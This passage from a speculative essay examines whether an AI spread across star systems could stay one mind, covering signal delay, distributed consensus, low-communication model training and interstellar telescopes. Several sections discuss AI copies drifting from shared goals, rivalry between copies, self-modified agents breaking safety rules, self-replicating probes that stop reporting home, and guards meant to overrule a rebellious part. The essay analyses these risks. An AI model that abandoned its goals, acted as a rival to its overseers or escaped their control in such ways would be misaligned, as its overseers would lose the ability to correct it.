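Slowing the processors would make the delay shorter relative to each step. If each processor in the two-star mind took 4.25 years per step, S would be 1, as in the brain. But each would complete only 47 steps in two centuries, fewer than a modern chip performs in a ten-millionth of a second.

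Minds may also have strong reasons to think faster. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Keith Henson imagines human minds copied into computers and competing on speed of thought. If they ran a million times faster than a brain and wanted replies within what felt like two seconds, they would all have to live within 300 m of each other. Henson calculates that 28 million of them could fit in that space. A reply from a spacecraft ten light-years away would seem to take 20 million years. He concludes that fast minds would stay in small, dense communities and have no use for computers the size of a star system.

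Readers of the article responded that fast minds could work on other projects while they waited for a reply, or that designers could make them more patient. Either would help with boredom and idle hardware, but the reply would still take 20 years by an ordinary clock.

Bennett considers whether a mind could have a longer coherence window. In his account, the window must be long enough for signals to cross the system, but the mind's ingredients usually have to last throughout the window to exist together. In a human brain, patterns of activity last about 10 to 100 milliseconds. An ant colony has ingredients that last much longer, such as scent trails that persist for hours. With signals at a centimetre per second and ingredients that last 10,000 seconds, the bound would allow a colony up to 100 m across if it used a hub. Bennett doesn't conclude that ant colonies are conscious, because they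 would also have to meet his other conditions.

An AI could do what the ants do on a larger scale, since computer memory can hold data unchanged for decades. The bound therefore allows a moment 8.5 years long, but only if everything in it stays the same for that long. Such a moment could include a long-term plan, but not a passing thought or a view through a telescope, which would end too soon.

### A slow mind made of fast ones

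Sandberg's preferred answer to signal delay is a hierarchy in which small groups of parts run fast and handle urgent work, while larger groups exchange signals more slowly and guide them. He argues that people already work this way, with low-level systems in the brain controlling most perception and movement and slower systems stepping in when necessary. Consciousness can lag behind an action by several hundred milliseconds, yet people still feel that they consciously controlled it. He conjectures that a mind with more levels could be much larger without losing its sense of unity.

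In his later post, he applies the idea to a whole civilization. The civilization could be so large and slow that the universe seems to move at a convenient speed, even though its individual members are so fast that the universe seems frozen to them.

The two-star mind would need a much wider range of speeds than a human mind. By Sandberg's figures, the slowest level of a human mind is a few hundred times slower than a neuron. In the two-star mind, a Dyson swarm at each star would complete about 134,000 cycles during one cycle of the whole, and a planet-sized computer would complete 2.7 billion. Nothing we know of thinks as one mind across such a range, so the human example is only weak support for the idea that a two-star mind could.

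### What the top level could decide

Suppose a problem arises at the other star and the top level has to consult the part at the Sun, a round trip of 8.5 years. A decision is useful only if:

time for which the problem matters > 8.5 years

A steering fault in a Dyson swarm would have to be handled locally. By Lacki's estimate, the resulting collisions could destroy the swarm within a couple of days, but the part of the mind at the Sun wouldn't learn of the fault for four years. Attacks, urgent repairs and any negotiation that couldn't wait nearly a decade for a reply would also have to be handled locally.

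Choosing the next star to visit passes the test because a probe at 0.2c needs at least two decades for most such journeys, so the choice still matters after a consultation. The top level could also divide long research projects among the stars, or decide how much energy each should use for computing and how much for new probes.

These decisions would be rare but could be very detailed. At a gigabit per second, each star could send about 2.7 × 10^17 bits in one cycle, enough for 17,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model from the previous section. The top level could therefore send detailed instructions for thousands of possible situations, but only those it had foreseen.

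Every order would also arrive out of date, because it would be based on information that had left the receiving star 8.5 years earlier. If the AI redesigned itself every year, it would have gone through eight new versions in the meantime. The local part would have to judge whether the order still made sense. If it could refuse, the top level would be more of an adviser than a controller, but if it had to obey, it would sometimes carry out instructions it knew to be wrong.

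This weakens Sandberg's comparison with human consciousness. A person who becomes aware of an action half a second late can still stop many actions, such as walking across a room or writing a letter, because they take longer than that. Most actions at another star would have ended years before the top level heard about them, so any sense it had of being in control would be mistaken.

### Whether delay destroys unity

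A thought experiment by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff helps to separate delay from distance. In *The Story of a Brain* (1981), scientists keep a dying man's brain alive in a bath and give it pleasant experiences by making its neurons fire in the right patterns. One night a drunken watchman splits the brain in two.

The scientists plan to connect the halves of the brain with wires, but someone objects that the signals would take slightly too long. The rest of the brain would run at its normal speed, so the overall pattern would be wrong. Radio has the same problem. The scientists then give each half a machine that plays back the signals it would have received from the other. No signal has to cross the gap, so they can move the halves to different laboratories and eventually run them on different days.

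Ten centuries later, people all over the galaxy each look after a single neuron. Two of them realise that if distance, connection and timing don't matter, then one neuron of each kind, firing once, would be enough to produce every possible experience. That would discredit the brain science that persuaded everyone to start the project. So at least one of the conditions they had dropped must matter, but Zuboff doesn't say which.

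The parts of the two-star mind are far apart but still have real connections between them, as in the brain with wires. The scientists' objection that a delay in one place changes the pattern if everything else runs at normal speed therefore applies to it too. If every neuron and every connection slowed down by the same factor, the pattern would stay the same, and the mind might remain unified, at least on the theory that Zuboff's scientists accept.

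If a signal normally takes 20 milliseconds to cross between the halves of a brain, and the halves were moved 4.25 light-years apart, the whole brain would have to run about 6.7 billion times slower. It would have less than one second of experience in 200 years.

Slowing everything down keeps the original mind but makes it almost useless. A hierarchy avoids this by letting the local parts run fast, so it can do useful work. But this is the uneven slowing that the scientists objected to, and it produces a different kind of mind, if it is one mind at all.

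The playback machines also have a counterpart in AI. The part of the AI at each star could predict the other part's signals and carry on without waiting for them. If the predictions were good enough to replace the real signals completely, each part could think alone, and there would be two minds instead of one.

### One mind, many, or no definite number

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson (2023) question whether there has to be an exact number of minds. In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, they describe a computer called Aleph that orbits a planet and works with 200 robots on the surface. If Aleph does all the thinking, there is one mind with 200 sets of sensors. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only passes on messages, there are 200 minds. If both think, and the links between them are almost fast and direct enough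 to make them clearly one mind, the number may be indefinite.

In one of their examples, 16 robots judge that a field of flowers is 50 per cent blue, and four judge that it is 70 per cent blue. Aleph could combine the estimates:

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54 per cent

It could then send the result back, and the robots could adjust their own estimates. Plans could combine in a similar way, with the stronger plan winning whichever part it came from. For example, a robot's plan to pick one flower, with a strength of 3.4, would beat Aleph's plan to pick another, with a strength of 2.6.

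If Aleph were at the nearest star, its combined estimate would come back 8.5 years later, when the flowers would probably be dead. Its plan would arrive long after the robot had picked a flower, so the two plans would never compete. Old records would remain useful to both sides, but perception and action would be local. Schwitzgebel and Nelson say that gaps in space don't matter when signals cross them "without meaningful delay", and that condition would no longer hold. By their reasoning, the system would be much closer to 201 minds than to one.

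If Aleph moved away gradually, there might be no exact distance at which one mind became many. Schwitzgebel and Nelson say the change could be sudden, like water freezing, but see no reason to expect that in every such system. Bennett's formula gives a definite maximum size, but that size is only as exact as the value used for the coherence window, and his own estimates for the brain vary by a factor of ten. This uncertainty does little to make the two-star mind more plausible. Even with a window of half a second, the upper end of the range Sendall gives for living brains, the maximum width is 75,000 km, and the nearest star is more than 500 million times that distance away.

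### Experience and action

Unity can mean that a mind has its experiences together, or that its parts act together. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) illustrate unity of experience with a man drinking tea, who feels its warmth, tastes the cake crumbs in it and remembers his past as parts of one experience. They define a conscious subject as a group of experiences that belong together in this way, but allow that several such subjects could work together as a single person.

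Split-brain patients may be an example. Surgeons once treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain, which left the halves working unusually independently. Schechter argues in *Self-Consciousness and ‘Split’ Brains* that each of these patients has two minds, both with experiences and intentions, but is still one person like anyone else. Part of her reason, explained in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains: The Capacity for Self-Distinction*, is that both minds feel and move the same body, so neither can use it to distinguish itself from the other. Parts of an AI at different stars would have separate hardware and could easily tell themselves apart, so this reason for counting them as one would not apply.

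Unified action can survive much longer signal delays than unified experience can. Henson mentions Magellan's expedition, which left Spain in 1519 and was out of touch for three years. Magellan died on the way, and his crew chose new leaders and finished the voyage. The expedition served the Spanish crown throughout, but nobody would say that the king and the sailors shared a mind.

An interstellar AI could work in the same way without unified experience, or any experience at all. A superintelligence is defined by what it can do, so the limits that Bennett and Sendall set on conscious moments don't rule out one whose parts are at different stars. They do count against the stronger claim that it would perceive and think as a single being.

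To act together, the parts need shared memory and a common policy, so that one part keeps a promise another has made without first asking about it.

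## Keeping distant parts in agreement

Parts of an AI that are too far apart to think together can still act as one agent if they have the same records, policy and goals. A policy is a rule that determines what a part does in each situation it might meet. If two parts don't share records, both might send a probe to the same star. If they share records but follow different policies, each might leave the star to the other. If their goals differ, they could use the same records against each other.

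Computers on an ordinary network have a milder version of the records problem, and computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s.

### Which event came first

In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a way to order events without accurate clocks. One event happened before another if both took place on the same machine in that order, if the first was the sending of a message and the second its arrival, or if a chain of such steps connects them. If no chain connects two events, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other.

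Each machine keeps a counter, adds one at every event and attaches the number to its messages. On receiving a message, it sets:

new counter = larger of (own counter, counter on the message) + 1

If part A of an AI sends a message when its counter reads 41, and part B's counter reads 30 when the message arrives, B's counter jumps to 42. An effect therefore always has a higher number than its cause. A fixed ranking of the parts breaks ties, so all parts that have a record of the same events put them in the same order.

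Lamport pointed out the resemblance to special relativity. If A and B are ten light-years apart and at rest relative to each other, an event at A is concurrent with any event at B that happens less than ten years before or after it, and observers in relative motion can disagree about which came first. The counters still give both parts the same order, but only after the messages arrive, and for concurrent events that order is a convention.

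*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a Google system that uses a later version of these counters to train language models on separate groups of chips. Each machine stores its own count and the latest count it has received from every other machine. The system uses them to save consistent checkpoints without stopping. If A and B were ten light-years apart, A would record its state and send a marker in year 0, B would record its own state when the marker arrived in year 10, and A would have the result in year 20. The AI could restart from this checkpoint, even though it combines A's state in year 0 with B's state in year 10.

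### Answering now or agreeing first

The CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, is about consistency, availability and partition tolerance. A system is consistent if every answer includes the latest change made anywhere, available if every working part answers every request, and partition-tolerant if it keeps running when messages between its parts fail.

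Suppose part A changes a record while its link to part B is down, and B then gets a question about that record. B can either give an answer that may be out of date or leave the question unanswered while it waits for the link. A system whose parts are cut off from each other therefore has to give up either consistency or availability.

For any decision due within ten years, parts ten light-years apart are cut off from each other, even if the link between them works. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, applies the theorem to an AI that stations copies of itself in distant places so that it can react faster there. He also cites a 1985 result that, when messages can take arbitrarily long, the possible failure of a single machine rules out any guarantee of agreement in finite time, because the others can't tell whether a silent machine has failed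 or is only slow. Takahashi accepts that systems can often avoid both problems by waiting long enough for a failure to clear. The need to wait still limits how quickly a distributed system can guarantee a response.

### Two parts with conflicting evidence

Suppose part A of the AI is at the Sun, part B is ten light-years away, and both could send a probe to the same planet around a third star. The AI's policy is to launch only if the chance of life there is below 20 per cent. Each part has to decide within a year, because after that it needs its launch laser for other work.

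They start from even odds. A's telescope finds a gas that is four times as likely to be there if the planet has life. B's telescope finds surface conditions that are nine times as likely if it has none. If the two readings are independent, the results are:

- A alone: odds of life 4 to 1, a chance of 80 per cent
- B alone: odds of 1 to 9, a chance of 10 per cent
- both readings: odds of 4 to 9, a chance of 31 per cent

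A keeps its probe at home and B launches. Both have followed the same policy correctly but done opposite things, and given all the evidence, B should not have launched. If they had insisted on consistency, both would have waited ten years and lost the use of their lasers.

Each part eventually receives the other's readings, and the two can then merge their records without a central authority. Programmers do this with conflict-free replicated data types, data structures that give the same merged result whatever order the updates arrive in and however often each one arrives. A set of labelled readings works this way because each part adds only the readings it lacks. Both parts then calculate a 31 per cent chance of life. Without the labels, B might count A's reading twice if it arrived both directly and through a relay, and would then calculate odds of 16 to 9, or a 64 per cent chance.

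Merging corrects the records but doesn't bring back the probe. B can send a signal after it, which catches up at:

time since launch = 10 years ÷ (1 − v/c)

If the probe travels at 0.2c, the signal reaches it 12.5 years after launch, when it is 2.5 light-years from B. If the planet is farther away than that, the probe can still obey an order to fly past without building anything. At 0.9c, the signal would reach the probe 100 years after launch, when it is 90 light-years from B. An AI that expects to change its mind therefore has a reason to send slow probes.

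The parts could also agree on a rule beforehand. If the rule assigns this planet to B, B alone decides, and does so in time, but it uses only half the evidence and in this case decides wrongly. A more cautious rule allows a launch only if no reading from the other part could reverse the decision. If a single reading can change the odds at most 20-fold, B can launch only if the odds of life are below 1 to 80, so both probes would stay where they are. This rule prevents every launch that would be unacceptable given the combined evidence, but also many that would be acceptable.

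The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied such choices in their theory of teams, whose members want the same thing but have different information. A team can choose the rule that works best on average over everything its members might observe, but that rule won't always lead to the decision they would have made together.

### Training one model in several places

Merging is harder for what a model has learned, because that is spread across its parameters. In ordinary training, the chips exchange data after every step, a small adjustment of the parameters based on one batch of text. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced these exchanges. Each group of chips trained its own copy on its own text for H steps. The system then averaged the changes:

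average change = sum of (copy's parameters now − shared parameters at the last exchange) ÷ number of copies

It used this average, together with the direction of earlier changes, to update the shared model, and every group started again from the result.

Douillard and colleagues trained eight copies of a model with 150 million parameters, with an exchange between the copies every 500 steps. The resulting model did slightly better than one trained with an exchange at every step, despite each copy training on text about different subjects. They also tried intervals from 50 to 2,000 steps. At 1,000 steps, perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text) was 2.9 per cent higher than at 50. They call a single merge at the end of training sub-optimal.

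In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) extended the method to ten billion parameters and tested intervals of up to 300 steps between exchanges on smaller models. The method did worst when exchanges happened at every step. Among longer intervals, the loss (a measure of prediction error) rose with the interval, though less in larger models.

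In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) let copies of a model continue training while updates were in transit between them. For a 500-million-parameter model, updates that arrived up to ten steps late raised the loss by less than 0.2 per cent.

The table compares some of these results with ordinary training. Losses are comparable only within a row, because the experiments used different text and models. The losses for the 2023 experiment are the natural logarithms of its published perplexities.

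| Experiment | Parameters | Copies | Steps between exchanges | Loss | Loss with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues, 2023 | 150 million | 8 | 500 | 2.709 | 2.728 |
| Douillard and colleagues, 2025 | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 8 | 30 | 2.351 | 2.326 |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 2 | 30 | 2.086 | 2.090 |
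| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | 2.096 | 2.090 |

Longer intervals between exchanges gave worse results in *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025). With two machines, perplexity rose from 34.13 in ordinary training to 35.35 with an exchange every 128 steps and 36.37 with one every 512. With four machines, an interval of 128 steps beat ordinary training, but 512 steps was again worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes the harm from long intervals to the copies moving further apart before the merge, which makes the average of their changes less like the update that constant contact would have produced.

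In the largest of these runs, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026, *Covenant-72B*) trained a model of 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. They used about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and an average of 17 participants contributed at a time. The participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then spent 70 seconds on the exchange. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 against Llama's 84.3. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained on different text.

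In *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Each held only one stage of the model, so the data had to pass from machine to machine. That works over the internet, but a single pass would take years if the machines were at different stars.

Copies don't have to match exactly after each exchange. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces full synchronisation with partial mixing that keeps disagreement between copies low, and reports results comparable to, or nearly the same as, those of full synchronisation.

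Decoupled DiLoCo also gives up strict consistency. A central program merges the updates that have arrived and leaves out copies that have failed or fallen behind. When eight copies of a five-billion-parameter model were trained this way, exchanging each part of the model every 24 steps, the average score on text tests was 69.8 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent for ordinary training.

In a test on chips of different speeds, a smaller model averaged 51.4 per cent on text and 25.7 per cent on images when the program merged each update as soon as one copy had reported. Waiting for all eight copies raised the averages to 54.4 and 37.6 per cent. Pausing for up to one step so that more copies could report recovered almost all of the difference.

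### From hundreds of steps to ten years

In the Covenant run, a step took about 40 seconds. Ten years would contain:

3.16 × 10^8 seconds ÷ 40 ≈ 7.9 million steps

That is about 4,000 times the longest interval in the 2023 experiments, and nearly 50 times the length of the whole Covenant run. More bandwidth wouldn't help, because even if parts at two stars sent each other updates every minute, each update would arrive 7.9 million steps late. The longest delay that Douillard and colleagues tested in 2025 was 20 steps.

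The AI could train more slowly. At one step every 1.8 days, it would take only 2,000 steps between exchanges, but hardware that can do a step in 40 seconds would be idle more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The AI could use the spare time to process a larger batch of text in each step. Charles and colleagues found that low-communication training tolerates larger batches than ordinary training, though they did not test batches thousands of times larger.

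Averaging also depends on the copies staying similar internally. Suppose one unit responds to colour and its neighbour to shape in one copy, while the roles are reversed in the other. Both copies work, but in their average each unit responds a little to both and does neither job well. Copies that start from the same parameters usually avoid this for a while, and researchers have successfully merged models fine-tuned from a common starting point on different tasks. After millions of separate steps, we have much less reason to expect merging to work. If one part has redesigned itself, the two may not have matching parameters to average.

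The parts could instead exchange their observations and train on each other's data. Both would then learn from the same evidence, though each would receive the other's data ten years late. They would be two models with similar knowledge rather than one shared model.

### How copies come apart

Divergence is the growth of differences in memory, plans or goals between copies that began identical. Copying errors are probably its least important cause, because regular comparison and repair can keep stored data almost perfect for centuries. Differences in experience matter more: A and B ran identical code but acted differently because a single reading differed between them. Local training then builds such differences into the parameters, and each part's actions affect what it sees next.

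Context already affects how present models behave. The self-modified agents that Das and colleagues tested broke safety rules more often than unmodified agents with the same parameters. Some of the models that Menon and colleagues tested lost their goal only when they took over another model's record. Neither experiment measured how far two copies would drift apart over years in different surroundings.

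Probes that copy themselves are also subject to selection. If a trait leads some probes to leave more copies than others, and the copies inherit it, that trait becomes more common whether or not anyone wants it to. A probe that spent its energy on copying itself, and none on reporting home, might have such an advantage.

Suppose one probe in a million has a change that lets it leave 10 per cent more descendants per generation than the others. The changed probes become as numerous as the rest after:

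ln(10^6) ÷ ln(1.1) ≈ 145 generations

A generation that travels five light-years at 0.2c and then builds for 50 years takes 75 years, so this would take about 11,000 years. Fewer than three such generations fit into 200 years. Machines that copied themselves every six months inside one planetary system would reach the same point in about 73 years. Within 200 years, then, selection is mainly a danger close to home, where inspectors can reach the machines quickly.

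### Whether rules can hold copies together

Copies of the AI may stay aligned because they share the same code. One copy can work out what another would do with any particular reading, so it can plan around the other without waiting for a message. The AI can also store its basic goals and rules separately and forbid any part from changing them on its own.

A shared timetable lets both parts change a rule together. If A proposes a new rule in year 0, B receives it in year 10 and A receives B's reply in year 20, when the rule takes effect at both ends. If A and B propose incompatible rules, Lamport's counters and the fixed ranking select the same rule everywhere.

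If each change has to wait for the previous one, only ten fit into 200 years. B also can't be sure that its reply arrived, and an acknowledgement from A would leave A with the same doubt. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. Over a link that can lose messages, no number of messages can make both sides certain. Sending each message many times makes a failure unlikely, which may be good enough.

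Two copies of the same AI can also be rivals from the start. If each copy's goal is to secure as much energy as possible for itself, their goals differ because "itself" refers to a different machine in each. A goal such as protecting the people of Earth doesn't have this problem. But the builders would have to check every goal for this kind of self-reference, including any that training had produced without their knowledge.

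Even copies with compatible goals would find it hard to trust each other. B could send A a checksum of its code, but that would prove only that B had the file, not that B was running it, and the checksum would be ten years old when it arrived. If A thought B might have drifted, it could build defences. B would see them ten years later and might conclude that A had drifted.

Whether the copies stay aligned therefore depends largely on how much they change between messages. Copies that never learn could follow common rules for a very long time. An AI that keeps improving would have to slow its redesigns to match the timetable or accept that its parts will differ.

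### A singleton across light-years

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and control the major features of its domain. A world government on Earth wouldn't qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

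A singleton that rules by command would react very slowly to events ten light-years away. If B rebelled, A would learn of it in year 10, and a force travelling at 0.2c would arrive in year 60. An industry that doubled every year, the rate Binder estimates for a fully automated economy on Earth, could grow from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's output in 44 years. Even if A's response travelled at light speed, B would have 20 years, enough for its industry to grow a millionfold.

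A could try to predict a rebellion. Takahashi argues that an agent seeking a lasting advantage has to predict its rivals further ahead than the signal delay and its own reaction time combined. He adds that many prediction problems get harder so quickly with size that extra computing power helps only a little. For example, if each additional year of forecast doubled the work, a thousand times as much computing power would extend the forecast by only about ten years. He thinks control by outward expansion is possible only under many strict conditions.

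Bostrom's singleton can contain many independent agents without a central commander, and he counts agents with fundamentally the same values as a single agency in a broad sense. A moral code could also form a singleton if its followers favoured each other and could detect and punish anyone who broke it. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He also thought this singleton might be permanently stable if its security technology could stop internal challengers.

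A singleton of this looser kind could survive years of signal delay, because each part would act on the common values without waiting for orders. It would still need a way to deal with a part that abandoned those values. Guards stationed at each star could respond at once, but they would have to be powerful enough to overrule the local part of the AI, and A could check their loyalty only through reports that were ten years old.

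## What a telescope spread across space could see

Astronomers measure how fine a detail a telescope shows, how much light it collects, and how old the information is when it arrives. Moving telescopes farther apart gives finer detail, but collecting more light requires more mirror area. Information from a distant star can't arrive faster than light.

### Detail from separation

Interferometry combines the light from separate telescopes so that they show detail as fine as a single mirror as wide as the gap between them. Light is a wave, so when two telescopes combine their light, the result is bright if the crests arrive together and dark if crests meet troughs. If the source moves sideways by a tiny angle, its distance from one telescope changes slightly more than its distance from the other. The result goes from bright to dark and back once that difference has changed by one wavelength,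 which sets the finest angle the pair can distinguish:

finest angle (in radians) ≈ wavelength ÷ separation

For telescopes 1 AU apart observing at one micrometre, the angle is 10^-6 ÷ (1.5 × 10^11), or about 6.7 × 10^-18. Multiplying by the distance gives the size of the detail. At ten light-years:

detail ≈ 6.7 × 10^-18 × 9.46 × 10^16 m ≈ 0.6 m

A pair of telescopes measures detail of only one size in one direction, so one pair can't make a picture. Each pair yields two numbers, the strength and the timing of the combined wave. A map of an Earth-sized planet with one point per square metre has about 1.3 × 10^14 points, and measuring that many numbers at once would take roughly ten million telescopes. The AI would also have to know the telescopes' positions to a fraction of a wavelength, about one part in 10^18 of the distance between them.

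### How much light a planet sends

The physicist Slava Turyshev works at JPL and favours using the Sun as a lens. Turyshev (2025), in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets*, calculates that a fully lit twin of Earth 32.6 light-years away sends each square metre of mirror 7.84 × 10^-4 photons per second for every nanometre of wavelength. At ten light-years the light is 10.6 times as strong. Visible light covers about 300 nanometres, and a half-lit planet gives off 0.32 times as much light as a fully lit one:

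7.84 × 10^-4 × 10.6 × 300 × 0.32 ≈ 0.8 photons per second per square metre

A fully lit planet would send 2.5, but it would then be almost directly behind its star. One photon per second is a fair round number. To collect 100 photons in a day from each square metre of the planet's disc, the AI would need:

mirror area = 100 × (1.3 × 10^14) ÷ (1 × 86,400) ≈ 1.5 × 10^11 m²

The required collecting area is equivalent to a single mirror about 430 km wide, or ten million mirrors each about 140 m wide. Two one-metre telescopes placed 1 AU apart would have the right separation, but would take about 260 million years to collect the same amount of light.

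These figures are minimums because they assume a cloudless, uniformly bright planet, perfect mirrors, and complete removal of the star's glare, though the star is about five billion times as bright as its half-lit planet. The array must also follow each patch of ground as the planet turns, and it cannot see the patch at night. Even then, a count of 100 photons varies by about ten from chance alone, so it gives the brightness only to within 10 per cent. Widely spaced mirrors are less accurate still, because they spread some of the light from each point across the rest of the picture.

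The mirror area needed grows with the square of the distance and shrinks as the exposure gets longer. A planet 100 light-years away needs 100 times the mirror area of one 10 light-years away. Imaging something that moves a metre in a second requires a one-second exposure, and therefore a mirror ten times as wide as the Earth.

In *The far future of exoplanet direct characterization*, Schneider, Léger and colleagues (2009) asked what it would take to see the shape of a ten-metre organism on a planet at Alpha Centauri. They called the requirements unrealistic and expected it to be many centuries before they could be met. Their numbers are hard to reproduce. They give a separation of 600,000 km for one-metre detail, but the formula above gives about 25 million km. They also give a mirror width of 3 million km for an organism moving at a centimetre per second. By the photon count used above,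 collecting 25 photons from each square metre in 20 minutes would take a mirror about 900 km wide, before any allowance for stray light.

Both sizes are far beyond present industry, but the smaller one would be easy for an AI with a Dyson swarm. At 10 grams per square metre, the weight of the thin collectors considered earlier, 1.5 × 10^11 m² of mirror would weigh 1.5 million tonnes. A full swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have nearly 300 billion times that area. But telescope mirrors must be more precise than solar collectors, and nobody can yet make them that light.

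### Radio telescopes as wide as the Earth, and wider

The finest images so far come from radio astronomy. Each station records the incoming waves against an atomic clock, and a computer combines the recordings later, so the telescopes need no physical connection. The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) links stations across the Earth in this way. At a wavelength of 1.3 mm it can distinguish angles of about 21 microarcseconds. (A microarcsecond is a millionth of an arcsecond, which is 1/3,600 of a degree.)

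In 2019 the EHT team published the first image of a black hole, M87\*, at the centre of the galaxy M87. SciTechDaily's *The First Monster Black Hole Ever Imaged Is Changing Before Our Eyes* (2025) reports that its bright ring is about 43 microarcseconds across and that the brightest part moved 30 degrees around the ring between 2017 and 2018. The team observed it 18 times in 2026, mostly between March and May, to record how it changes. Infobae's *México contribuye a un hito en la fotografía de agujeros negros* (2026) reports a first image from a single four-minute recording, which the team says should not be used for measurements. The other recordings are still being processed.

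Earth-based arrays have imaged only two black holes this closely, M87\* and the one at the centre of our galaxy. *Resolving Nearby Supermassive Black Holes with the Black Hole Explorer* (2026) attributes this limit to the Earth's diameter and to the atmosphere, which interferes with shorter wavelengths.

Astronomers have already combined radio telescopes in space with telescopes on Earth to span distances greater than the Earth's diameter. *Lunar Orbital VLBI Experiment* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists a NASA test in 1986, the Japanese HALCA satellite (1997 to 2003) and Russia's RadioAstron (2011 to 2019), which reached about 350,000 km from Earth. The paper's own experiment, LOVEX, uses a Chinese relay satellite in orbit around the Moon and has detected a distant quasar jointly with telescopes on Earth, at a separation of about 380,000 km. LOVEX is 30 times as wide as the Event Horizon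 Telescope but shows no finer detail, because it observes at a wavelength nearly 30 times as long.

The Black Hole Explorer (BHEX) would add a satellite that works at short wavelengths. *Towards direct imaging and orbital parameter estimation of supermassive black hole binaries* (2025) puts its resolution at about 6 microarcseconds. The mission is still a concept. *Black Hole Explorer Mission Development in Japan* (Akiyama, Honma and colleagues, 2026) gives autumn 2026 as the deadline for the proposal to NASA and 2031 as the planned launch date.

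The table applies the resolution rule to each instrument and ignores the supply of light.

| Instrument | Width | Wavelength | Finest angle (microarcseconds) | Detail at 10 light-years | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHT | 12,700 km | 1.3 mm | 21 | 9,700 km | Working |
| RadioAstron | 350,000 km | 1.3 cm | 8 | 3,500 km | Ended in 2019 |
| LOVEX | 380,000 km | 3.6 cm | 20 | 9,000 km | First detections |
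| BHEX | 30,000 km | 0.9 mm | 6 | 2,800 km | Proposed |
| Solar gravitational lens | 1.5 million km (ring of light around the Sun) | 1 micrometre | 0.0001 | 50 m | Simulated |
| Two optical telescopes 1 AU apart | 150 million km | 1 micrometre | 0.0000014 | 0.6 m | No design |

None of the radio instruments could map a planet like Earth, even with finer resolution. Turyshev estimates that present arrays would need thousands of hours just to detect the faint radio waves from such a planet 32.6 light-years away.

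### Linking optical telescopes

Visible light gives finer detail than radio at the same telescope separation. But astronomers can't record its waves as they do radio waves, because a receiver that measures the wave itself, as in the laser links described earlier, adds noise that would drown out the light from a faint planet. Optical telescopes therefore have to combine the light itself, and existing arrays are only a few hundred metres wide. Over long distances, too many photons would be lost.

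In 2012 Daniel Gottesman, Thomas Jennewein and Sarah Croke proposed using entanglement instead. Two stations share an entangled state in advance, and each measures the arriving starlight together with its half of that state. The stations then compare their results by ordinary messages to find the difference in timing between the two light waves, without sending the starlight from one station to the other.

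Laboratories have begun to test the idea. *Entanglement Assisted Non-local Optical Interferometry in a Quantum Network* (2025) describes an experiment that used entangled memories in diamond to compare weak light at two separate stations. *Memory-Assisted Nonlocal Interferometer Towards Long-Baseline Telescopes* (2025) describes a link through 20 km of optical fibre. It could also correct for light reaching one station later than the other, if the delay was no longer than the time light takes to travel 1.5 km. The light came from a laboratory source that imitated a star.

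With telescopes 1 AU apart, starlight can reach one of them 8.3 minutes before the other. The memories would have to preserve a fragile quantum state for that long, which is 100 million times the delay in the fibre experiment.

### The Sun as a telescope

The solar gravitational lens, which earlier sections considered as a message relay, could also be used to photograph distant planets. Turyshev (2026), in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-like Exoplanets with the Solar Gravitational Lens*, simulates a one-metre telescope 650 AU from the Sun, observing a twin of Earth 98 light-years away. The lens projects a 1.3 km wide image of the planet, so the telescope must scan it, spending half an hour at each point in a grid of 128 by 128 points about ten metres apart. This would take one spacecraft 341 days.

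At each point the telescope receives about 80,000 photons per second from the planet and 6.2 billion from the Sun's corona. What matters is how far the signal stands out from random variation in the total:

signal-to-noise ratio = 80,100 × √1,800 ÷ √(6.2 × 10^9) ≈ 43

A computer then has to undo the lens's blur, which reduces the ratio to between 7 and 10. The simulation started from an Apollo 17 photograph of Earth and recovered details 200 to 230 km across, enough to show continents. In principle the lens could show details about 500 m across at that distance, so the practical limits are noise, sampling and the planet's changing clouds.

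Turyshev says the study doesn't validate the propulsion, the communications or the equipment that would block the Sun's light. Each such telescope would also serve only one star, as would a relay at the focus.

He concluded in his 2025 survey that the lens is the only method that appears able to provide both the resolution and the light to map an Earth-like planet. But by his figures, a 162 km wide array of mirrors could get a usable signal in about 2.4 hours if engineers could control the light paths to within nanometres. An AI with two centuries and a large industry might overcome that engineering obstacle.

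### What sensors at other stars would add

Telescopes at different stars could measure distances extremely well. Parallax is the apparent shift of an object when an observer looks at it from two places:

distance ≈ separation ÷ shift in radians

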